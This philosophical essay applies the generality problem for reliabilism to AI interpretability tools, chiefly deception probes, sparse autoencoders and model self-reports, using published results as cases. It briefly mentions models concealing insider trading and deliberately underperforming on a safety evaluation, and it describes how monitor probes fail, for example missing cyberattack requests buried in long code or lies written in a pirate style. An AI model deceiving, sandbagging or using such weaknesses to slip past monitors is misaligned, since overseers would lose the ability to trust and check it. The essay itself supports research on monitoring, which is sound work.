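# The Generality Problem for Reliabilism Applied to AI Interpretability Methods

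## Reliabilism, the generality problem and the tools in question

Reliabilism is a theory in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. In its best-known form, process reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Looking at things in good light usually produces true beliefs, so those beliefs are justified, unlike beliefs produced by wishful thinking. Since its beginnings, the theory has faced what philosophers call the generality problem. Any process fits many descriptions, some broad ("seeing") and some narrow ("seeing a large object at noon through a clean window"), and the rate of true beliefs changes with the description. Reliabilism on its own does not specify which description determines whether a belief is justified.

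The same difficulty arises for researchers who study what happens inside AI models. Much of this work is called mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a neural network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. A researcher may conclude from a tool's output, for example, that the model knew its answer was false. How far to trust that belief depends on how often the tool leads to true beliefs. The tools discussed here are probes, sparse autoencoders and models' reports about themselves.

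Durán (2025) argues for "computational reliabilism", which extends reliabilism to beliefs that scientists take from algorithms, including machine learning. He contrasts it with the view that trust in an algorithm has to come from showing how it works. Interpretability tools are meant to show how algorithms work, but they are algorithms too, and anyone who believes their output needs some reason to think it is usually right. The philosophers who worked out the generality problem wrote about eyesight, memory and inference, and the interpretability papers below report scores on test sets without mentioning process types. Treating those scores as cases of the generality problem extends the philosophy, and none of these papers does so explicitly.

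### Goldman's definition

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (1979) tried to state when a belief is justified without using terms that already involve the idea of justification, such as "has good grounds", "knows" and "shows that". He instead used terms such as "believes", "true" and "causes". He compared ways of forming beliefs that nearly everybody regards as bad, such as confused reasoning, guesswork and hasty generalisation, with perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection. The bad ones produce false beliefs much of the time. He therefore proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process or processes that cause it, where reliability is, to a first approximation, the tendency to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.

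Justification then comes in degrees. Jones's belief that he has just seen a mountain goat is better justified if he had a good look from 30 yards than if he caught a glimpse from far away. Goldman's explanation is that people form false beliefs more often from distant glimpses.

Goldman set no exact threshold for reliability and did not require perfection, so a justified belief can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) says only that the required share of truths is well above one half. Goldman also did not settle whether "tendency" means the actual long-run frequency of true beliefs or the frequency across possible cases. He treated inference separately, because good reasoning from false premises can't be expected to reach the truth. A reasoning process only has to be conditionally reliable, meaning that enough of its conclusions are true when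 its premises are. Its conclusion is then justified if the beliefs that went in were justified too. This clause covers most beliefs that people form with interpretability tools, since a researcher typically infers "the model lied" from "the score is high".

### Why a single episode has no reliability

A process token is a single episode in which a particular person forms a particular belief at a particular time. It happens once, and the belief is either true or false, so the token has no rate of producing true beliefs. Only a process type, a repeatable kind of process that the token falls under, can produce true beliefs, say, 80% of the time. In *How to Think about Reliability*, Alston (1995) draws a comparison with clocks and medicines, where calling one reliable is a claim about how it would perform over many uses.

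Every token, however, falls under many types. The standard example comes from Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. Smith has good eyesight and knows her trees. On a sunny afternoon she looks out of a window, sees a maple in plain view, and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. Everyone agrees that she is justified. Her one token is an instance of all these types, among others:

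- forming a belief by sight;
- going from a retinal image with such-and-such exact features to the belief that a maple is nearby;
- judging what kind of tree something is from the shape of its leaves;
- naming the species of a tree that stands behind a solid obstruction.

Sight in general is fairly reliable, and judging that a maple is near from a visual experience of its characteristic leaves is much more so. But Smith saw the tree through a window pane, which is a solid obstruction, and identifying trees behind solid obstructions is generally very unreliable. His belief therefore counts as fairly well supported, very well supported or hardly supported at all, depending on which type of process is used to assess it. Reliabilists call the type whose reliability settles the matter the relevant type. Conee and Feldman argue that until someone explains what makes a type relevant, the theory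 has no consequences for Smith's belief or anyone else's.

Let *t* be the token and *T* any type it belongs to. The reliability of *T* is the probability that a process of type *T* yields a true belief. The token alone does not determine this number, which can be 0.7 for one choice of *T* and 0.99 for another.

Once we have chosen a type, such as "forming a belief by sight", we still have to decide which occasions of seeing to count. We might count only those in daylight, or also those in imaginary worlds full of painted scenery. The cases that count make up the type's range of evaluation, and choosing this range is easy to confuse with choosing the type. Conee and Feldman borrow a rule from Alston, on which a type is reliable if it would produce a high proportion of true beliefs over a wide range of situations that people typically encounter. They add that the generality problem arises whichever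 rule one adopts.

### What a solution has to do, and how it can fail

A solution to the generality problem has to be principled, meaning that a general rule picks the right type. This holds even when the type seems obvious, as when Smith looks at a tree in good light. Conee and Feldman argue that picking types case by case is no theory, because anyone can pick a type that fits the verdict they already hold. They compare it to announcing that "the suitable type of horse" wins races and, when asked which type that is, waiting for the finish and then listing the winner's qualities. The general rule may be vague and may vary with context, but it has to give an answer wherever there is a definite fact about justification.

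A rule can be general and still useless, for instance if it groups lucky guesses with careful observation. Conee and Feldman therefore also require that the rule make defensible classifications, meaning that the reliability of the types it selects must plausibly correlate with how well justified the resulting beliefs are.

Conee and Feldman's remaining condition is that a solution stay true to reliabilism. A theory that recognised just two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", would give plausible verdicts, but they would depend on what counts as adequate evidence rather than on reliability. Conee and Feldman regard this as a theory about evidence stated in reliabilist terms. The condition matters for interpretability because a researcher who defends a result by saying that it came from "a well-validated probe, properly applied" has chosen a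 type that is reliable more or less by definition.

Richard Feldman (1985) had already described the two ways to choose the wrong process type in *Reliability and Justification*, which Alston quotes at length. He calls one the single-case problem. A type can be so narrow that it has only one instance, and its record is then 100% if that instance produced a true belief and 0% if it produced a false one. If every type were this narrow, all true beliefs would be justified and all false ones unjustified, so being justified would be no different from being right. Kampa, in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, gives the example of his own belief that he is writing a certain essay. The belief counts as perfectly justified under the type "inferring that one is writing this essay on January 1 at noon", which is more than he would claim for it.

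The no-distinction problem comes from types that are too broad. If the relevant type for every inference is "inferring", then the conclusions of a careful deduction and a hasty generalisation are justified to the same degree. Even a type that sounds informative can be too broad. Conee and Feldman's example is "brief and hasty scanning", which Goldman had listed as a poor way to form beliefs. A glance is enough to know that there is a tree in the backyard, but not to know how many leaves it has.

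Alston thinks the single-case problem rests on a mistake. He argues that reliability is a disposition, like the elasticity of a rubber band that nobody ever stretches. A type with one actual instance therefore has whatever reliability it *would* show over a suitable range of cases. This avoids the absurd result that such a type must be either 100% or 0% reliable, but it depends heavily on which cases count as suitable. Alston says they must be numerous and vary along the relevant dimensions, and that circumstances must be restricted somehow, because almost any way of perceiving would fail in a strange enough environment. Choosing those cases involves much the same decision as choosing a type.

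Conee and Feldman concluded that the prospects for a solution were "worse than bleak". Reliabilists have since proposed solutions based on the mechanism that produces a belief, on statistics, and on the context or purpose of the person judging. Kampa, who offers a statistical solution, grants that no earlier proposal has won wide acceptance.

### Reliability and consistency

Engineers often call a device "reliable" if it repeatedly gives the same reading. In epistemology, reliability concerns truth, and repeatability alone is better called consistency. A bathroom scale that always reads 5 kg too high is consistent, but everyone who believes its readings is wrong about their weight.

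Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, tests scales separately for accuracy and consistency. To test accuracy, it compares each scale's readings with those of a calibrated laboratory scale at seven weights from 25 to 200 pounds. To test consistency, it weighs the same thing repeatedly and compares the readings. If a scale does well on consistency, owners can infer that a change in the reading reflects a change in weight. The owner of the broken scale can therefore weigh herself in January and March and form a true belief about how much weight she has lost, even though both readings are false.

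As the scale shows, reliability is a property of the way we form a certain kind of belief from an instrument's readings, not of the instrument alone. The same readings can serve well for one kind of belief and badly for another. This is true of all three interpretability tools.

### Probes

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. A probe is a small classifier that takes some of these activations as input and gives out a score for a property such as deception. The simplest sort is linear. If *h* is the list of activations at one layer, for one word or piece of a word, the probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results up, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

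score = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

The weights *w* and the constant *b* are learned from labelled examples. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers from around 2016 to 2019 used probes to test whether features such as syntactic categories or sentence length could be recovered from a layer's activations. Today safety researchers train them to catch lies. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trains its probes on up to about 153,000 transcripts to give 1 for a falsehood and 0 otherwise, and a score above a threshold raises a flag.

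From the flag, a researcher concludes that the target model, the one whose activations went in, was lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because it suggests intent, and try to detect what they call knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. By this definition, a knowing falsehood can happen to be true, so a researcher who reads a flag as "this statement is false" has formed a different belief, with a different error rate. Even if the activations carry information about lying, the model may not use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) separates these two claims: a probe measures whether a concept can be decoded, while finding out how the concept affects the output requires an experiment that changes the activations.

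### Sparse autoencoders

A probe looks for one property that somebody chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second neural network that learns a whole dictionary of properties without labels. It takes in the target model's activations *x* and tries to rebuild them as a sum of a few dictionary items:

*x* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₙ*d*ₙ.

Each *d* is a direction in activation space, and the matching *z* gives its strength for the text at hand. In a common version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the *z*'s, which pushes most of them to zero. The result is a list of active items for each piece of text. Interpretability researchers call these items features. To find out what a feature stands for, a person or another language model reads the passages on which it is most active and writes a short label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".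 When the feature becomes active again, the researcher believes that the target model is representing the Golden Gate Bridge.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean something inside the network, which philosophers would call the vehicle of a representation, or what that thing represents, which is its content. Here, an SAE feature is the item in the dictionary, and its label is a hypothesis about its content. A false label can make the researcher's belief false even if the SAE reconstructs the activations very well.

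Consistency and reliability are also easiest to confuse in the case of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. With a dictionary of about 131,000 items for one part of Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were common to the different runs. This is poor consistency, but whether it is also poor reliability depends on which beliefs one bases on the dictionary. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, points out that, mathematically, infinitely many dictionaries can rebuild activations equally well from few items. Two dictionaries can therefore differ without either being wrong, as long as nobody treats either as the one true list of units the model uses. Paulo and Belrose advise against treating them that way.

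### Self-reports

The easiest way to learn about a model's states is to ask it a question in ordinary words, which it answers with a statement or a number. *Don't Ask* (2026) explains that numerical ratings appeal to people without access to the activations because they seem to offer a continuous measure of an internal state. Researchers can also compute a number from the probabilities behind the answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues ask "Did you respond truthfully?", subtract the log-probability of "Yes" from that of "No", and use the difference as a baseline to compare their probes with. In either case, the researcher comes to believe that the model is in the state, or has the disposition, that it reports.

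A model's report about itself can be true without introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model because it was trained to. The paper counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate and causally depends on the state it describes, by a route that does not run through the model's own earlier output. A reliabilist need not require all of this. If models nearly always describe their architecture correctly, people who believe them on that subject form true beliefs at a high rate, whatever the cause. The problem arises when someone applies that rate to questions about the model's present states or motives, on the ground that "asking the model" is one process.

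### A flag on one transcript

Suppose a probe flags a transcript and a researcher therefore believes that the model lied. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) includes a case study that nearly fits the generality problem. A user asks a model whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. About 450 statements, with 6 to 12 transcripts each, give over 5,000 transcripts per model. The researchers train each probe on transcripts from a single model, then score it on three other kinds of lying to find out whether it detects lies in general or only the kind in its training data.

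In an invented example, the probe flags 200 transcripts in a month. Half are short exchanges like those in its training data, and 90 of those 100 flags are correct. The rest are long coding sessions, where only 30 of 100 are correct. The flag in question fell on a short exchange. The person reading it could put its precision, the share of such flags that are correct, at 90% by counting only short exchanges, or at 60% by counting everything the probe flagged on this model. If nine in ten of next month's flags fall on short exchanges, the overall precision rises to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%, even though the probe handles both kinds of text exactly as before.

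A still broader type would include all probes, even those for sentence length, and would give a flag for lying the same justificatory status as a verdict on grammar, which is the no-distinction problem. We can also keep narrowing the type to short exchanges about geography, then to this statement, and then to this transcript, which gives the single-case problem. Goldman's tentative suggestion that relevant processes might have to be content-neutral doesn't obviously help. It would exclude "believing whatever the Pope asserts" even if the Pope were infallible. Applied to instruments, it would seem to exclude "believing whatever this probe flags" as well, and leave only something as broad as drawing conclusions from evidence. When the probe flags this transcript, is the relevant type "probe", "this probe on this model", or "this probe on inputs like this one"?

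## What goes into the description of an interpretability process

All three answers describe the flag correctly, but a more specific description of the process that led from a transcript to the belief "the model lied" can include at least eight details. The table below adds them cumulatively, one per row. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights, which a company replaces when it trains the model further.

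| Feature added | The type now reads | Cases that drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Method family | believing what a probe indicates | SAE features, self-reports |
| Property detected | … about deception | probes for grammar or sentence length |
| Target model and checkpoint | … in the March version of model M | other models, older versions of M |
| Layer and position | … from layer 20, at the last word of the answer | probes that read M elsewhere |
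| Trained instance | … using these particular weights | probes with other training data or another random seed |
| Input distribution | … on short factual exchanges | coding sessions, role play |
| Decision threshold | … when the score is above 0.9 | cases that only a lower threshold would flag |
| Use of the output | … and concluding, without a further check, that the model lied | readers who check the transcript first, or who conclude only that the statement is false |

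The order is arbitrary, and the features overlap. Picking one trained probe normally settles its layer and the property in its training labels.

Each row makes the class of cases smaller, but it need not make the process look more reliable. Weatherson's *The Temporal Generality Problem* describes someone who believes that Barack Obama is the president after reading it in The Onion, a satirical newspaper. This process is very reliable if described as believing something because a newspaper printed it, highly unreliable if described as believing something because The Onion printed it, and, at least in 2012, very reliable again if described as coming to believe that Obama is the president.

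### Which features make a difference

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models, updated the models, and scored the unchanged probes again. Each combination of model, property, update, layer and random seed got its own score, which comes close to specifying a separate process type for every measurement. The score was AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Of 2,520 combinations, 768 (30%) lost at least 0.05. The share was 2% after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and 45% after fine-tuning, which trains the model further. An engineer who has just fine-tuned a model could quote 30% for updates in general or 45% for fine-tuning, and the share also varies with the property detected. These percentages measure how often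 probes got worse rather than how often beliefs were false, but the choice of class affects both in the same way.

Where in the text a probe reads also matters. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained probes to tell human from AI-written German texts in six open models. He then moved the probes between each model's base version and its assistant version and measured the loss in d′, the distance between the two classes in standard deviations. Probes that read the words of the text lost at most 0.15 on average. Probes that read the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, lost 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper third of the layers. Many of the probes on the text started with perfect scores, which can hide a loss, but even on the short chat messages, where they did not, the largest loss was 0.16. The description "a probe moved from the base model to the assistant"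 therefore covers two processes that differ greatly in how much d′ they lose.

Some features change individual verdicts but barely affect reliability. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) varied the numerical precision and the batch size (the number of texts processed together). On prompts, 0.076% of the probes' verdicts changed, and no probe's accuracy moved by more than 0.47 percentage points. These changes are small enough that a reliabilist can probably leave batch size out of the description. Once the model starts writing, though, rounding differences sometimes change the word it produces. Where the text of two runs differed for this reason, 12.9% of verdicts changed. Khatri attributes this to the text rather than the arithmetic, so the relevant feature there is the probe's input.

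The threshold is easy to leave out because AUROC doesn't depend on it. A probe with an AUROC of 0.97 ranks deceptive transcripts above honest ones very well, but someone still has to choose a threshold before the ranking can support a belief about a particular transcript. A strict threshold usually produces fewer flags, and a larger share of them are correct.

The last row of the table concerns people. Someone using a probe to study the network looks at its score over a whole test set and believes that layer 20 carries information about deception. Someone using the same probe as a safety monitor looks at one flag and believes that the model has just lied. These beliefs can have very different error rates. People also bring their own evidence. Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that the person who acts on a model's prediction is often an expert who has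 already formed a preliminary judgement.

### Process, environment and time

Some of these features arguably don't belong in a description of the process at all. Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, warns against running three questions together:

- Which process are we calling reliable?
- In which environment? A process may yield mostly true beliefs beside one pile of rocks and fail a few feet away.
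- How far back in time does the process go? Remembering something might include the original learning, or only the recall.

Lyons reserves the name "generality problem" for the question about the process, though he accepts that someone could use it for all three.

Reliabilists who agree about the process may still disagree about which environment matters. Lyons lists several candidates, including the environment in which the person uses the process, a set of "normal" worlds, and the environment for which the process was designed. These philosophers had eyes and memories in mind, but their disagreement also applies to instruments. Suppose an engineer builds a probe for short factual exchanges and a colleague runs it on coding sessions. If the environment of use counts, the colleague's beliefs are only as good as the probe's record on coding sessions. If the environment it was designed for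 counts, the probe's record on short exchanges supports them. That looks wrong for an instrument, since a kitchen thermometer's good record in kitchens is no reason to trust it in a furnace. One reason to favor the design view is that the colleague may have no way of knowing that the conditions have changed, and it seems harsh to call her beliefs unjustified.

The input distribution seems to belong partly to the process and partly to the environment. Text length affects a model's activations, much as lighting affects vision. Lyons counts lighting as part of the process, because his solution to the generality problem types processes by their algorithm together with the conditions that systematically affect it. The share of transcripts that are deceptive seems to belong to the environment, because it doesn't affect the score of any single transcript, but it has a large effect on how many flags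 are correct.

### One flag and several correct figures

In an invented example, a laboratory test (setting A) runs a probe on 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 honest transcripts. The probe catches 95% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. In everyday use (setting B), deception is rare and harder to spot. With the same threshold, the same probe catches 60% of 100 deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 3% of 9,900 honest ones.

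| | Setting A | Setting B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive and flagged | 950 | 60 | 1,010 |
| Honest but flagged | 10 | 297 | 307 |
| Deceptive but not flagged | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Honest and not flagged | 990 | 9,603 | 10,593 |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 99.0% | 16.8% | 76.7% |
| Accuracy (share of all outputs that are correct) | 97.0% | 96.6% | 96.7% |

Precision in B is 60 / (60 + 297), or 16.8%. In general, if *p* is the share of transcripts that are deceptive, *r* the share of those that the probe catches, and *f* the share of honest transcripts that it wrongly flags, then

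precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The formula separates two causes of the drop. If the probe had kept its rates from A, it would have raised 95 correct flags and 99 false ones in B, for a precision of 49.0%. The rarity of deception alone thus halves precision, and the probe's poorer performance on the new transcripts lowers it further, to 16.8%.

A single flag from setting B can be described in several ways. As a "flag from this probe", it comes from a process that is right 76.7% of the time. As a "flag from this probe in everyday use", it comes from one that is right 16.8% of the time. A philosopher who judges processes in the environment for which they were designed could even defend 99.0%, if the engineers designed the probe for A. Reliabilists want a process to be right well over half the time, so the belief that the model lied is justified under two of these descriptions and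 clearly unjustified under the other, even though the probe, the transcript and the person reading it are the same.

Accuracy doesn't reveal any of this, because it is nearly the same in A and B. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) equates the chance of forming a true belief from a model with the model's accuracy over the relevant situations. That is correct for someone who forms a belief from every output, including the 9,643 transcripts in B that the probe does not flag, but badly wrong for someone who forms a belief only when a flag appears. A device that never flagged anything would be 99.0% accurate in B, which is higher than the real probe's accuracy.

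Reliabilism's usual wording permits both ways of counting. In Palermos (2023), in *Dimensional Reliabilism*, the phrase "more true beliefs than false ones" turns out to have at least four readings for any process that sorts things into yes and no. With TP and FP for correct and false flags, and TN and FN for correct and mistaken non-flags, they are:

- precision, TP / (TP + FP), which is 16.8% in B;
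- negative predictive value, TN / (TN + FN), which is 99.6%;
- recall, TP / (TP + FN), which is 60%;
- specificity, TN / (TN + FP), which is 97%.

Palermos argues that the right choice of measure depends on what a person wants to know. An art collector who wants to be sure that a painting is a Picasso before she buys it needs precision, but if she wants to buy every Picasso, she also needs recall. A company that wants to find most of its model's lies needs recall too. Precision seems the natural measure for the belief that one flag produces, because recall and specificity take as given whether the transcript is deceptive, which is what the reader of the flag is trying to find out.

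Even the precision figure for B applies only to a reader who believes every flag. Suppose a careful colleague reads all 357 flagged transcripts and throws out 270 of the false flags and, by mistake, 6 of the correct ones. Of the 81 that remain, 54 are correct, or 66.7%. Her beliefs come from a more reliable process, even though she uses the same probe on the same transcripts.

### Why more data does not settle it

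A larger test would make both the 16.8% figure and the 99.0% in A more precise, but the two figures estimate different quantities. With 357 flags, the 16.8% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and with a hundred times as many flags the margin would be about 0.4 points. Grote and colleagues explain that a success rate on random samples is a good guide to future cases from the same distribution, but that statistical learning theory gives no guarantee for cases from a different one.

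The pooled figure has the further problem that it changes with the mix of transcripts. With ten times as many from B and the same number from A, it falls to 34.2%.

More data can show that A and B differ, which is useful. It also lets the researcher split B into narrower classes, each with its own correct figure, which gives her more candidates to choose from.

Statisticians call this the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) distinguishes two versions. The metaphysical version is a problem for theories on which every event has one true probability, while the epistemic version is about which class a person should use. The paper holds that probabilities are constructed and argues that the reference class problem is not a problem. Agreeing would be difficult for a reliabilist, because reliabilism was supposed to settle whether a person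 is justified in holding a belief. If 16.8% and 76.7% are equally good answers, then the belief is unjustified relative to one class and justified relative to another, and there is no further fact about whether the person who holds it is justified.

### When the model changes after the test

So far the probe and the target model have stayed the same. In practice, an engineer might validate a probe in January, the company might replace the model's checkpoint in March, and the probe might raise a flag in April. Shire and Kim (2026) studied this kind of case in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. Their probes looked for harmful prompts, with a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless ones. They kept the probe and threshold fixed and replaced the model with a later version.

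In the worst of 18 cases, an update of the open model Mistral-7B, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, and the share of harmful prompts flagged rose from 40% to 79%. If one prompt in a hundred were harmful, precision would drop from about 28% to 5%. AUROC fell by only 0.0058, so an engineer who checked only AUROC would have noticed almost no change. Another update cut the share of harmful prompts caught from 74% to 37%. In seven of the 18 cases, the share of harmless prompts flagged changed by no more than a factor of two.

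Weatherson argues that time creates a separate generality problem, because one belief is the end of many process tokens. A man who travels from Michigan to a friend's flat in New York finishes several journeys with his last step, including the walk from the subway and the whole trip. If he is good at finding his way on foot but bad at catching planes, the walk is a reliable process and the whole trip is not, so asking whether his *arrival* was reliable makes no sense. The belief in April likewise ends both a short process that begins with April's activations and a long one that begins with January's validation.

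We can often deal with this by including the history in the description of the process type. In another of Weatherson's examples, someone believes an astrologer who says that Napoleon will win the 2013 US presidential election, and deduces that there will be an election in 2013. Deduction is normally reliable, but Weatherson says that this last step is really deduction from an unreliably formed belief, which is an unreliable process. Similarly, we can describe the engineer in April as believing a probe that somebody validated on an earlier checkpoint, and experiments like Shire and Kim's can estimate how reliable that is.

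Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, argues that a reliabilist has to say whether a process's whole record counts, or its record so far, or only its recent results, and that choosing a process type does not settle this. Storm forecasting, for example, has become more accurate with better instruments, and a more erratic climate may make it less accurate again. Suppose that 855 of a probe's 900 flags before an update were correct, and 40 of its 100 flags since. Its flags have been correct 89.5% of the time overall, but 40% of the time since the update. One could include the period in the process type, but Frise replies that the right type would then be even harder to identify than people had thought.

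Weatherson thinks that redescribing the last step fails when somebody uses a device to check its own reliability. Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the probe still works after the update. She sees that it has flagged a transcript, concludes that the model lied, and infers from these two beliefs that the probe got this one right. If the probe is reliable, each step looks reliable. But the whole procedure checks an instrument by trusting it, so any instrument would pass. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith therefore says that the whole process is unreliable, and Weatherson agrees that a reliabilist should say this. Her last belief then comes from both a reliable short process and an unreliable long one, which makes it both justified and unjustified. To avoid the contradiction, a reliabilist would have to find a natural description under which the last deduction is unreliable. Weatherson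 doubts that there is one, though he does not regard the argument as a conclusive refutation.

The engineer can do better by using evidence that does not come from the probe. Shire and Kim took stored prompts that their data sets labelled harmless, scored them on the updated model, and moved the threshold until the probe again flagged 1% of them. In all nine cases in the first phase of their study, this brought the false-flag rate on other harmless prompts back to within about 2% of its target.

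## Probes: how reliability changes with the property detected and the inputs

To catch its model lying, a company can train one probe for deception in general or a separate probe for each kind. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compares these options on ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers by Google's open model Gemma 2 9B.

They built on a method that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published in 2025. The researcher supplies a true statement as the model's answer, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive (together called an instruction pair). The researcher then trains a linear probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model was given. The training leaves out the last five tokens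 (words or pieces of words), so the text breaks off before it turns out to be true or false. These probes scored AUROCs above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

On Gemma's answers, a probe with the original instruction pair averaged only 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a dataset of straightforward lies that the model was instructed to tell, but 0.374, which is worse than guessing, on one where the model was under pressure to contradict a fact it had learned. Natarajan and colleagues then used an AI model to write new instruction pairs, including one for each of 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, bluffing and hoaxes. The best single probe, chosen using held-out samples from three of the datasets, averaged 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, a gain of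 0.108.

The larger gain comes from what the paper calls a post-hoc oracle, which means running all the specialised probes on each dataset and reporting the highest score. Someone monitoring a model can't do this, because it requires knowing which answers were deceptive. The highest score may also be high partly by chance. Suppose 16 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and each measured score is typically off by 0.03. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 16 scores will average about 0.75. Real probes score the same transcripts and share some of their errors, so the actual inflation is probably smaller. Still, a "matched" type chosen after seeing the scores is uncomfortably close to Conee and Feldman's "suitable type of horse".

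Natarajan and colleagues ran two checks that are less biased against the broad type. First, they generated a test set for each of the 16 kinds of deception, so they knew beforehand which probe should do best. The matched probe beat the original one on 12 of the 16 sets but ranked among the top three on only 8. Second, they chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a probe picked at random. So part of the advantage of matching is real, but 0.108 overstates what a user would gain.

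The sixteen probe names also do not necessarily refer to sixteen different processes. The scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated at 0.84 to 0.97. Saying that a flag came from "the forgery probe" instead of "the white-lie probe" therefore adds little, because the two probes give high scores to nearly the same transcripts.

Suppose the standard probe flags an answer that Gemma gave under pressure. If the process type is use of the standard probe on any answer, its average score is middling. But on answers given under pressure, this probe tends to rank the honest ones as more deceptive, so believing the flag looks unjustified if we define the type that narrowly. The probe for dishonesty under pressure scores 0.697 on the same answers, which is better but only weakly supports a belief about any one of them. We can also narrow the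 type by input. Probes that the researchers trained and tested on separate parts of the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a similar case from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers. Only a probe trained on Liars' Bench itself detected the lies on the benchmark's questions about hazardous knowledge.

### Which details of the training matter

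Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the instruction pair, set of facts, layer and token position. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while layer explained 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and token position 0.6%. On the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. A description that gives a probe's layer but not its instruction pair therefore omits the factor that explains most of the variance in these probes' AUROC.

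Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that all these probes scored the same fixed data, so the 70.6% measures differences in what the probes learned. It doesn't measure how well a single trained probe performs on new inputs.

Wording can matter less than this. The probe in *Did you lie?* (2026) reads a model's activations while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. The researchers also trained two versions using follow-up questions about whether the answer was honest or truthful. The median balanced accuracy (the average of a probe's accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, although the wording made more difference for some models. A reliabilist could often leave the wording of the follow-up question out of the type.

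### New inputs, same property

The clearest failure on new inputs involves a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks, rather than deception. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes several such probes for prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One scores every token and takes a weighted average. After training on short prompts, it missed 9.98% of attack requests in short prompts. It missed 87.88% when the harmful requests came before, after or in the middle of long stretches of computer code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens.

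Surrounding a request for help with an attack with a lot of code doesn't change the property the probe is meant to detect. The researchers attribute the missed attacks to averaging, which dilutes the signal when only a small part of the prompt is harmful. They found two remedies. A probe of the same design that also trained on long prompts missed 1.34% of the long attacks, though the training cost 22 times as much. A new design, which averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, missed 3.03% without training on any long prompts.

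The original probe is thus good at finding attacks under the type "this probe on short prompts" and bad at it under "this probe on long prompts". The retrained probe finds far more attacks in long prompts, but a flag from it is weaker evidence for believing that the prompt is an attack. On long harmless prompts, the retrained probe raised false flags 1.17% of the time, compared with 0.0% for the original. If one long prompt in a thousand were an attack, about 8% of the retrained probe's flags would be correct, compared with at least 20% of the original's, provided the original's true false-flag rate is no higher than 0.05%.

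Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, changed only the style of writing. Four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 answered 1,000 factual questions honestly and then, on instruction, falsely. Probes trained on these answers scored at least 0.998 on further answers of the same kind. Kumar then told the models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, Shakespeare and a five-year-old, and ran the same probes again:

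| Size of Gemma 3 (parameters) | Plain answers | Average over eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12 billion | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27 billion | 1.000 | 0.485 |

Telling the largest model to talk like a pirate made the probe nearly useless. Kumar then trained probes on plain answers plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four. These probes averaged 0.979 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 on the 27-billion-parameter one, and Kumar concludes that the fragility came from narrow training data.

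In the second experiment, a probe trained only on plain answers also did well on the 27-billion-parameter model, averaging 0.921 on the four unseen styles, compared with 0.485 in the first experiment. Kumar attributes the difference to reading layer 34 instead of layer 27. If that is right, most of the recovery came from changing the layer, and training on varied styles added only about 0.06.

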